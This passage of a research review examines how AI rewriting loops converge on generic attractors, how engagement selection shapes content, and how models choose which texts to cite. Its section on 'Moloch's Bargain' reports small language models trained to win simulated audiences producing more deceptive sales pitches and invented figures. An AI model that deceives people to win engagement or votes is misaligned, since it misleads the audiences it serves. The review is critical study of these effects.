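Post-training probably widens the gap between how rewriting affects manner and how it affects content. Human raters mostly agree in disliking abuse, and when Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training, the training seemed to strengthen the pull toward low toxicity. Raters have much less reason to object to a summary that mentions the sprained ankles and omits the custom fit. The instruction also matters, because a model free to invent can replace bad news with something pleasant, while a summarizer can mostly only leave things out.

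### Image loops and "visual elevator music"

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator made the next picture from that description. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the 700 runs covered 100 deliberately varied starting scenes at each of seven temperatures.

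One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. Its pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or a lonely tree. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music" and count 12 dominant motifs.

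The number 12 comes from a procedure that sorts the final descriptions into groups and picks the number of groups beyond which adding another helps little. The same procedure gave about 15 to 20 groups when applied to each temperature separately. Some of the 12 groups are broad, such as "sports and action imagery" or "domestic scenes and food imagery". The runs lost most of what distinguished their starting scenes, but they did not all end in the same picture, so the paper's statement that diversity "collapses entirely" is too strong.

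Randomness made little difference to where the runs ended. At the highest temperatures, LLaVA's descriptions changed more from one round to the next, by an average of about 0.22 instead of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means identical meaning. But the final descriptions were about equally far from the starting ones, 0.87 against 0.85, and the same motifs appeared at every temperature. Hintze and colleagues then tried 16 pairings of four generators with four describing models, and found generic images again. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, compared with 0.2% for the choice of generator.

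A 50-word description can't cover everything in a picture, so the generator has to fill in the rest in every round, presumably with whatever is most typical. The instruction to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic skies and grand interiors. Hintze mainly blames the training data, telling Scimex that what the training images have in common "is what we take pictures of". This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the training data.

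### Models talking to copies of themselves

A conversation between two copies of a model is also a closed loop, though each copy sees the whole exchange and not just the last message. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 200 such conversations, started with prompts as open as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations included Sanskrit terms, strings of emoji, empty messages or talk of cosmic unity. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

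Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that it had not trained the model to behave this way. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that training made Claude friendly, open-minded and curious, or "kind of a hippie", and that two copies answering each other amplify this slight tendency as an image loop does. One of Anthropic's observations fits this explanation, though it was not designed to test it. When the copies could end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, by which time they had reached the philosophy and the gratitude but not the bliss.

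The attractor has changed across Anthropic's models. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 32% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 ended in bliss, but none did from the 4.5 generation onward. Instead, 57% of Opus 4.6's conversations dwindled to single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking.

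*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) appears to contradict this. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still reaches the bliss attractor within the first half of a dialogue, as do models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The disagreement may come partly from labeling. The judge in that study, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted a final stage of "symbolic compression" as bliss, while Anthropic might have put some of those dialogues in its separate emoji category. Both sets of results show that open-ended self-conversations still end in characteristic ways, and that retraining can change what those endings are.

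More structured conversations have attractors too. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style. After they subtracted the average for each topic, debates between copies of the same model started near other models' debates and ended in a region of their own. The same pattern appeared when the models had neutral roles instead of assigned sides. These regions mostly reflect habits of discussion, such as flattering the partner or commenting on the conversation itself. The models' opinions did not consistently become more extreme.

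### Fixed points and prior expectations

Perez and colleagues treat an attractor as a fixed point, a value that further rewriting leaves unchanged on average. Research on iterated learning offers another account of attractors. In its experiments, each learner sees the previous learner's examples, guesses the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next learner. When people learned the relation between two quantities this way, their chains drifted toward a rising straight line, whatever relation the first person had seen.

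In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish showed mathematically why this happens. A learner's prior is the probability P(h) that the learner gives each rule h before seeing any examples. Suppose that everyone has the same prior, and that after seeing examples d, a learner picks each rule with its updated probability P(h | d). If the rules in use at some stage are distributed according to the prior, the examples they produce appear with their overall probability P(d). The next learner then picks rule h with probability

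Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h),

where the sum runs over all possible examples. So the distribution reproduces itself, and under mild conditions chains approach it from any starting point.

Unlike a chain at a strict fixed point, a chain of such learners keeps changing, but it spends more time on the rules that seemed likelier at the start. If a prior gave lighthouses 70% and cathedrals 30%, about 70% of chains would show a lighthouse at any late stage, but each chain would occasionally switch. The image loops resemble this pattern. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Both accounts can be true, since an average may stay fixed while individual texts or images keep changing.

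Perez and colleagues avoid the language of priors because models may not have expectations in the way people do. Their results add a practical reason for caution, since the same model had different attractors under different instructions. If a chain reveals a prior, it is the prior of a model under a particular instruction, so we can't infer from one experiment what the model favours in general.

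### From closed loops to culture

The image loops can't show that AI is already causing cultural stagnation, because they contain no audience, no new material and no rival producers. Some writers have still drawn that conclusion from them, as in The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation*, whose headline describes the stagnation as "already happening".

The chains in these experiments are also far longer than those most content goes through. A news story might pass through a translation tool, a summarizer and a chatbot, but probably not through 50 rewritings with no person in between. If each step covers 5% of the remaining distance to an attractor, three steps cover about 14%. One pass has a larger effect when the first step makes most of the change, as in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's summaries. Thousands of people who each use a chatbot once can also shift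 a culture's average without any chain. The direction in which a model changes text is therefore a better guide to its effect on culture than the end point of a long chain. Programs that work for hours on their own output are closer to the experiments. In Anthropic's automated tests, about 13% of interactions reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns, even though the tests gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks or roles.

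Even a little new human work can keep a culture well away from the attractor. Suppose that human work averages 0.6 on some trait, that a model's attractor is at 0.2, and that each round of rewriting moves the average 5% of the remaining distance toward the attractor. Without new human work, the average eventually reaches 0.2. If new human work replaces a tenth of the texts after every round, the average settles at about 0.48. This protection weakens if the people producing the new work have picked up the model's habits.

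Different models also change content in different directions. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the distance between the models' final replies was on average 23.6% smaller than when each model talked to itself, so most of the difference remained. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Perez and colleagues alternated two models in some of their chains and often, but not always, found an attractor between the two models' own. A culture that uses many models need not converge on any one model's attractor, although a few influential models could still shift the rest.

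People's choices can oppose the pull too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), where the loop also retrained the model, filtering the text for quality roughly halved the speed of convergence. Choices can change the end point as well. The share of angry headlines settled at 40%, but if readers had copied all headlines equally, the machine's rewriting would eventually have eliminated the angry ones.

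## Which content wins when producers compete for engagement

In the headline example, readers copied angry headlines 1.5 times as often as calm ones, but nobody wrote new headlines in response. People who earn money from attention do respond. An advertiser, a campaign or an influencer posts a batch of variants, checks which ones got the most engagement (clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares), and bases the next batch on those.

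Generative AI strengthens this selection by letting producers afford larger batches of variants. If the variants' engagement follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Selection also raises traits that correlate with engagement without causing it, because the selection term in the Price equation is a covariance. If exaggeration has a correlation of 0.2 with engagement, picking the most engaging of 100 variants raises exaggeration by about half a standard deviation, even if the producer never thinks about it. Accuracy would rise in the same way if accurate posts got more engagement.

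Meta has automated much of this loop for Facebook ads. An advertiser writes ad text, a language model suggests variations, the advertiser picks up to five versions, and Facebook favours the ones that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained the model on past results. Meta collected pairs of ads that differed only in their text and marked the one with more clicks per view as better. It then used these pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback, with Facebook users in place of paid raters.

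In a ten-week test in 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers, those with the tuned model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good ads. They also created 18.5% more ad variations, so there were more ads to select from in the next round. During training, the model tended to write overly long ads, so Meta added a penalty for length. A drift toward exaggeration would be harder to spot. The test measured clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether customers liked what they bought.

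### What people react to and what they say they want

A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants more of the same. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten reactions, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. A user writing an angry reply may do both without wanting to see more tweets like it.

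Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared these reactions with people's stated wishes. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the users about every tweet in a mixed order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (0.75 among political tweets), and more hostility toward the user's political opponents, by 0.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.47 means that a random ranked tweet is angrier than a random one from the newest set about 63% of the time.

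Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they preferred unranked political tweets to ranked ones by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So for politics at least, the ranking selected tweets that held people's attention but that they said they didn't want.

Ranking tweets by what users say they want to see can also introduce bias. When Milli and colleagues kept the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, anger fell and happiness rose. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20 per user, half of them already chosen for engagement, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

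A ranked feed can also keep influencing what people see after they stop using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news outlets, 27% more from political activists and 22% more from entertainment accounts. People who switched to it used X more and began following more conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still reflected the earlier ranking.

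But sites can keep users without promoting outrage. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. A browser extension changed the desktop feeds of several thousand of them for six months, and the rest served as a control group. One of the five rankings tested promoted posts that software rated as compassionate or well reasoned and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets. Averaged over all five, daily time fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. The gap between users' feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but users also reported slightly worse experiences.

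### Training models to win over an audience

These experiments changed which existing posts people saw. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead studied how a producer changes when it learns from its audience. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

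OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou used these reactions in two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate only the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that message. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful traits.

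El and Zou summarize the results as a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split, so "7.5% more engagement" means that the characters chose the trained model's post 57.5% of the time. Because every character had to choose one of the two messages, the results don't show that posts got 7.5% more likes or that shops would sell 6.3% more.

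The first two pairs also combine results from different models or training methods. For example, the 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation came from Qwen. The table matches each gain with the harm from the same trained model.

| Task | Model and training | Choices won | Trait | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
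| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

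Relative changes look large when the starting rate is low. Qwen's flagged posts rose 188.6%, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. That is still a serious change, because at those rates a million posts would include about 31,000 more flagged ones. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is much weaker evidence, because Llama's flagged pitches rose only from about 23 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training.

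"Disinformation" here means any number or statistic that is not in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80. The check would also flag a correct figure from outside the source, and it would miss a false claim without numbers. Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported figures after training, so winning more often did not always require adding more of them.

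El and Zou also tested some of the pitches on people. In 925 choices, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated customers. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, although the choices are less independent than the significance test assumed because they came from a small group judging the same 49 products. Participants also didn't buy anything. A real customer can return a misdescribed phone case, leave a bad review and avoid the seller next time. The simulated customers could do none of this, so their choices can't show whether deception would still increase sales after customers found out.

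The results also do not establish that the audience preferred the deceptive messages. Any retraining can make a model follow its original instructions less closely, which would raise the rate of invented details even if those details won no extra votes. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would separate the two explanations, but El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with each other. When they described the audience by age, sex, education and income instead of by character, the average rise in campaign disinformation disappeared, but misrepresentation still rose by 18%.

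### When good content survives

Real audiences can also become choosier as content gets worse. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-evolution between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, work out when this is enough to sustain good content.

The model has m producers, who each publish one item per round. A good item costs its producer c_H and a poor one costs nothing, but both earn the same reward r per view. Each of n viewers has time for a fraction σ of the items. Passive viewers choose at random. Active viewers search, which lowers their payoff by c_A, and watch poor items only if they have time left after the good ones. A good item is worth b_H to a viewer and a poor one b_L. Over time, producers and viewers shift toward whichever strategy currently gives them the higher payoff.

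Suppose a share x of the items is good, and that this is enough to fill a viewer's time (x is at least σ). An active viewer then sees only good items, while a share 1 − x of what a passive viewer sees is poor. Searching therefore gains the viewer mσ(1 − x)(b_H − b_L). If good items are plentiful, this gain is small because random choice works nearly as well. If they are too scarce to fill the time, active viewers end up watching poor items as well. The gain is largest in between, at x = σ, so searching can pay only if

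mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) > c_A.

The cost of producing good content, c_H, must also be less than rn, the reward for an item that everyone watches. Good content can survive if both conditions hold, though it usually shares the market with poor content. Otherwise, good content and active viewers both disappear.

Good content may win even when very few viewers search for it. In one of Chujyo and colleagues' examples, there are 20 producers and 100 viewers with time for half the items, the reward per view is 1, the difference in value is 3, and both costs are 2. The model settles with 93% good items and fewer than 4% of viewers searching. Extra views are valuable enough to producers that a few selective viewers make quality worthwhile, and everyone else benefits without searching. When the reward per view is lower relative to the cost of good work, all viewers may have to search, and the share of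 good items can still be lower, as in another example where it is 60%.

Even under favourable conditions, a market that starts with almost no good items and almost no active viewers stays that way. Viewers have no reason to search when there is almost nothing good to find, and because so few of them search, producers have no reason to make good items.

The model suggests that a large increase in low-quality content is not enough to drive out good content. If people watch a fixed number of items however many appear, adding poor ones makes random choice worse and searching more valuable. Good content could still be driven out if the added items also make searching harder, or if machine-made items look good enough to fool people who search. Chujyo and colleagues assume that people who search always recognize quality, and they did not fit the model to data, so it can help researchers decide what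 to measure but can't predict what will happen on any actual platform.

### Producers who can see what is popular

Producers in that model respond only to rewards, but most platforms also show them which rival works are popular. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this information on 1,008 people. Each participant saw up to 12 black-and-white pixel drawings, chose one, changed between one and 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the collection. The goal was to make a drawing that later participants would choose. The experiment ran 128 separate collections for 60 rounds each. In half of the collections, participants could see how often others had chosen each drawing.

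Where people could see popularity, they tended to build on drawings that were already popular, and success was more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all drawings are chosen equally often and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all the choices, was 0.69 when people could see popularity and 0.61 when they could not. The collections were also less varied and took longer to move away from their starting image when popularity was visible.

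Popularity counts changed how people drew as well as what they chose. With the counts, the odds that an edit turned the drawing into something fundamentally different were 16% lower, and the odds that it extended an existing pattern were 18% higher. For most of the experiment, other people rated these drawings as less creative and less attractive. In the last dozen rounds, the difference shrank and may have reversed, though the evidence for that is weak. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that small edits slow improvement at first but later protect good drawings from damage. A generator tuned on past clicks also starts from what was already popular, though the experiment did not involve AI.

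### Engagement with AI-made posts

Machine origin would be under selection like any other trait if it attracted or repelled audiences by itself. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in 239,526 Instagram images about the 2024 US presidential election. Images in meme format got more engagement. AI-generated images in general did not, but AI-generated memes got more than the meme format alone would predict. They attribute this to curation, since a person has to pick an output and fit it to a joke others will recognize. The comparison is observational, and the automated labels were only about 85% to 92% accurate, so labelling errors could hide a modest effect of AI origin.

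*The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) examined 2,021 Instagram posts from around the tournament that portrayed footballers in anime style. All 100 videos in a random sample were AI-made, so the study can't compare them with human-made ones. Posts that named certain AI tools got more engagement than others, but some of those tools were named in ten posts or fewer.

Experiments with AI writing tools test how having the tools affects people and their posts, not which content wins. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites one in which the tools increased engagement and the number of posts but made the content seem lower in quality and less authentic. People may simply be more active when they have help. The tool may even push them to be more active, as in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*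 (2025), where a chat assistant was instructed to encourage users to like and comment.

Machine origin has no consistent effect on how well content does. Novels that relied heavily on AI sold worse than others, while buyers of stock photos chose AI images even though they were labeled as AI. Researchers could test this more cleanly by showing the same post to similar audiences with and without an AI label, which would at least separate people's reaction to the label from their reaction to the content.

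### The traits that spread

The evidence is strongest for emotional force, especially anger about politics. Milli and colleagues compared tweets available to the same person at the same time, which rules out the explanation that angry people just follow angry accounts. A field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, found that toxic posts cause more engagement. In El and Zou's simulations, populist phrases such as "take back" became more common with both models, both training methods and both kinds of audience. But time on X rose under most of the alternative rankings, including the one that demoted outrage, so anger's advantage depends partly on how a platform ranks posts.

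There is good experimental evidence that familiarity helps content compete in one narrow setting, the pixel drawings, where seeing that a drawing was popular made people more likely to build on it. The success of memes fits this pattern. The World Cup videos also relied heavily on familiar material, with three franchises, *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece*, accounting for 60.1% of all mentions of anime titles, but that figure measures what people made, not what audiences preferred. Two players who appeared in few videos, Vozinha and Rayan Cherki, had some of the highest average engagement per video, while more common subjects such as Kylian Mbappé owed much of their total engagement to the number of videos about them.

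Fit to a niche matters because a variant that costs almost nothing to produce can be worth making for a very small audience. X's ranking promoted activists from a user's own political side more strongly than those from the other side, which favours content made for one camp. AI images took over some niche subjects in stock photography, which also suggests an advantage for niche content. Neither result shows that members of a small group engage more with a post tailored to them than with a general one. Testing this would require showing both versions to the same kinds of people.

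The evidence that speed helps is the weakest. About half of the World Cup videos that Chowdhury and Chang could check shared footage with another video, and the first and last known uploads of the same material were typically 1.3 days apart. Second uploads got 29% as many daily views per follower as the first, and later ones got 14%. Being early seems to help, but the difference could also arise because later uploads came from different accounts, or because Instagram, as it has said since 2024, favours originals over copies in its recommendations. The timings also measure the interval between uploads rather than the delay after a match, so they can't show whether producers who react to a goal within minutes do better than those who take a day.

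## Selection by machine readers

El and Zou had a language model play shoppers and voters. Outside the laboratory, models now make some such choices themselves. Employers use them to screen job applications, developers use them to grade other models' answers, and software agents can search or shop for a user. In each case, a variant can spread because a model picks it, regardless of what people would have thought of it.

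Search is the most familiar case. Programs have ranked web pages for decades, but users still chose among the links. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a shift from choosing among links to reading one machine-written answer. Someone who reads only that answer doesn't see the pages it leaves out. Google puts such answers, called AI Overviews, above its other results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found them on 13.7% of searches and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

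### Do models prefer machine-written text?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the machine descriptions and made the choices. Each pair appeared in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. A model that always did so would choose the machine text 50% of the time, so this habit tends to hide a preference for machine text rather than create one.

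The two descriptions also had to contain similar information. For products, GPT-4 reduced each human-written listing to a list of features, and the writing model received only that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model received the full text without the abstract, and a length limit. For films, it received only the title and year, so its summaries could differ from the human ones in facts as well as style.

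The machine text might still have been better written, so Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, to make the same choices without knowing who had written each text.

| Item | Machine writer | People chose machine text | Models chose machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
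| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, models chose GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, while the six people chose them 36% of the time. If those people were typical and picked the human version the rest of the time, GPT-4's descriptions would be chosen more often than human ones once models made just over a quarter of the choices (0.26 × 89% + 0.74 × 36% ≈ 50%). But six people are too few to establish that threshold, and they could also answer that they had no preference. The gap between models and people was smaller for papers, and it disappeared for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

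If each model preferred its own prose, different models would reward different writing, whereas a shared taste would push all writing in the same direction. To distinguish the two, Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices that models made between texts. After he adjusted for how much the models as a group liked each writer's text and how much each model favoured machine text in general, models preferred their own text by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

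Xu, Li and Jiang reached a different result for hiring, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The experiment used more than 2,200 résumés, according to the University of Maryland (2026). Models favoured résumés they had written over those by people or other models. The bias against human résumés ranged from 68% to 88%, even after controlling for content quality. But most of the work that Żatuchin reviews finds that own-model preference shrinks or becomes inconsistent once quality is controlled. In one study that paired equally good answers, eight of 20 model judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the others. The evidence that models share a preference for machine text is therefore stronger than the evidence that each model favours itself.

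Familiarity may explain the shared preference. In another study that Żatuchin reviews, model judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, no matter who had written it. Low perplexity means that a model can easily predict each next word. Machine text tends to be predictable because models write by picking likely words.

The bias can also enter before a chatbot reads anything. Neural retrievers, programs that find documents by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, often rank machine-written passages above human ones that say the same thing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to their training, which teaches them to treat superficial features of a text as signs of relevance. Older methods that match keywords don't consistently prefer machine-written text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact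 Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

### Quoting the same sentences and citing the same papers

Models that summarise a document also select which parts of it to keep. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the selections of 18 models with passages that people had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents. The people used Glasp, a highlighting service that one of the two authors operates. Each model ranked all the sentences in a document by importance, and the top fifth counted as its selection.

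In a typical document of 70 sentences, each human reader or model selected 14. Two human readers had about 4.1 of these in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7. Some overlap arises only because both members of a pair favour sentences of a certain length or near the start. After subtracting that overlap, the human readers shared 0.6 sentences and the two models shared 2.8, nearly five times as many. These two models were unusually similar; the median pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two human readers did.

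About half of the gap between those two models and the readers came from how selections were limited to 14 sentences. A model's 14 were its top choices, but a reader who had highlighted 20 had six removed at random. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe cut the models' selections in the same way, the two models agreed with each other about three times as much as two readers did, down from five times. The models also shared an instruction, while the readers had none. Giving a model a different goal greatly reduced its agreement with its own earlier selection, though it still agreed with itself more than two readers agreed with each other.

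The paper's title is a little too strong, because the best models agreed with readers about as well as readers agreed with one another. Any one model's selection may therefore be as reasonable as a person's, but selections vary less between models than between people. If 100 readers each quote their favourite sentences, the quotations will be spread over much of the document, whereas 100 capable models will quote many of the same sentences.

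In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar agreement about which papers to cite. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model to imitate another. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model was given 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and left out journal names and citation counts, which would have shown which papers were already famous.

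The 12 papers that each model cited most received between 23.3% and 30.2% of its citations, compared with 15.6% if it had picked at random. Each model also left between two and 20 papers uncited, although every paper came up about 30 times. The limit of ten citations mattered, because models without a limit cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no measurable favourites. Using several models reduced the concentration only partly, and even the best mixture kept about 55% of the average model's excess concentration.

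Eight experts in the field did the same task for 53 of the lists, and their choices were no more concentrated than random choices would be. One expert completed 41 of the lists, so the sample is narrow, but Alemohammad and colleagues calculate that it was large enough to detect a shared preference a tenth as strong as the average model's.

The models responded to what the papers were about. GPT-5 mini still preferred the same titles and abstracts after Alemohammad and colleagues moved them to different records or paraphrased them. The models tended to favour core methods and theory over applications. They may have learned this from real citation habits, or they may share assumptions about what a citable paper looks like.

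In a further experiment, papers written by eight models joined the pool after each round, until the original 120 made up a twelfth of it. The originals still received 15.6% of citations, almost twice their share. A simple preference for machine prose would have given them less than their share. The originals reported research, while the machine-written papers were reviews and position pieces, so the comparison isn't matched, but it suggests that subject matter can outweigh a preference for machine style.

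### AI articles in search results and chatbot answers

By June 2025, about half of new articles were machine-written, but machine-written articles made up a much smaller share of search results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* used 31,493 search terms that month and found that AI had written 14% of the articles on Google's first two pages of results and 7% of those ranked first. The share was 18% among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited.

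That comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because search results include articles from before ChatGPT. If half of the ranked articles were that old, the 14% that are machine-written would make up 28% of the newer ones. Machine-written articles would still be underrepresented, but they would not be rare.

Chatbots differ widely in how often they cite machine-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. AI had written about 16% of the cited pages whose text the researchers could retrieve. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, since the researchers' AI-text detector missed about three in ten articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written.

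Google's AI Overviews may favour AI-written pages. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that the Overviews cited AI-written documents more often than human ones, even after controlling for search rank. Most of the difference came from citations that were not among the search results. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, published by a company that sells AI detectors, examined 29,000 searches on health, finance, law and politics. It found that AI had written 7.7% of the cited pages that were among Google's top 100 results and 12.8% of those that were not.

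The laboratory preference and Graphite's result can both hold, because a page has to pass more than one filter. Search engines also rank pages by links and site reputation, and they try to remove spam. Suppose a search engine passes 10% of human-written articles on a topic to a chatbot, but only 2% of machine-written ones, because many of those are on obscure or spammy sites. If the chatbot then cites 20% of the human-written articles it receives and 40% of the machine-written ones, it cites 2% of all human-written articles (0.10 × 0.20) but only 0.8% of all machine-written ones (0.02 × 0.40), even though it cites machine-written articles at twice the rate once it receives them. Paired experiments like that of Laurito and colleagues measure only the chatbot's selection, not the search engine's.

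With the same numbers, a well-known site could get 4% of its machine-written articles cited (0.10 × 0.40). Selection would then favour machine prose from publishers that already have a good reputation. Graphite suspects that fully generated articles do worse than AI drafts heavily edited by people, but did not test them.

Style may also matter less than a page's basic features. *What Gets Cited* (2026) varied 18 features and measured whether six models still cited the page. The odds of citation fell sharply with every model when a page strayed from the topic, left out the price, had an old date or appeared lower in the list. The layout of the text made no difference. Because list position matters, a search engine's ranking can influence which pages a chatbot cites, even among those that reach it.

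The search system around a model can affect which sources an AI answer cites as much as the model does. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, examined one analytics company's records of which sites AI answers cite. Video and community sites received a median of 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, but between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Gemini is also a Google product, so the difference probably comes largely from how each service finds its sources. Services may therefore cite different sites even if their models tend to select the same kinds of content.

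### Moltbook, a forum for AI agents

On most of the web, people still read at least some of what machines select. Moltbook, a forum that opened in early 2026, is intended for AI agents as both writers and readers. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compares it to Reddit, as it has topic communities, comments and upvotes, but it limits direct human participation.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises several early studies. Agents produced stories about government, religion and identity. Their exchanges were shallow, and they replied to each other much less often than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. One study classed 27% of 44,000 posts as harmful. Attention was very uneven. *MoltGraph* (2026) counted 4,332 comments on 11 posts in a community called crab-rave, about 394 per post, compared with 2.4 per post in a larger community about agents.

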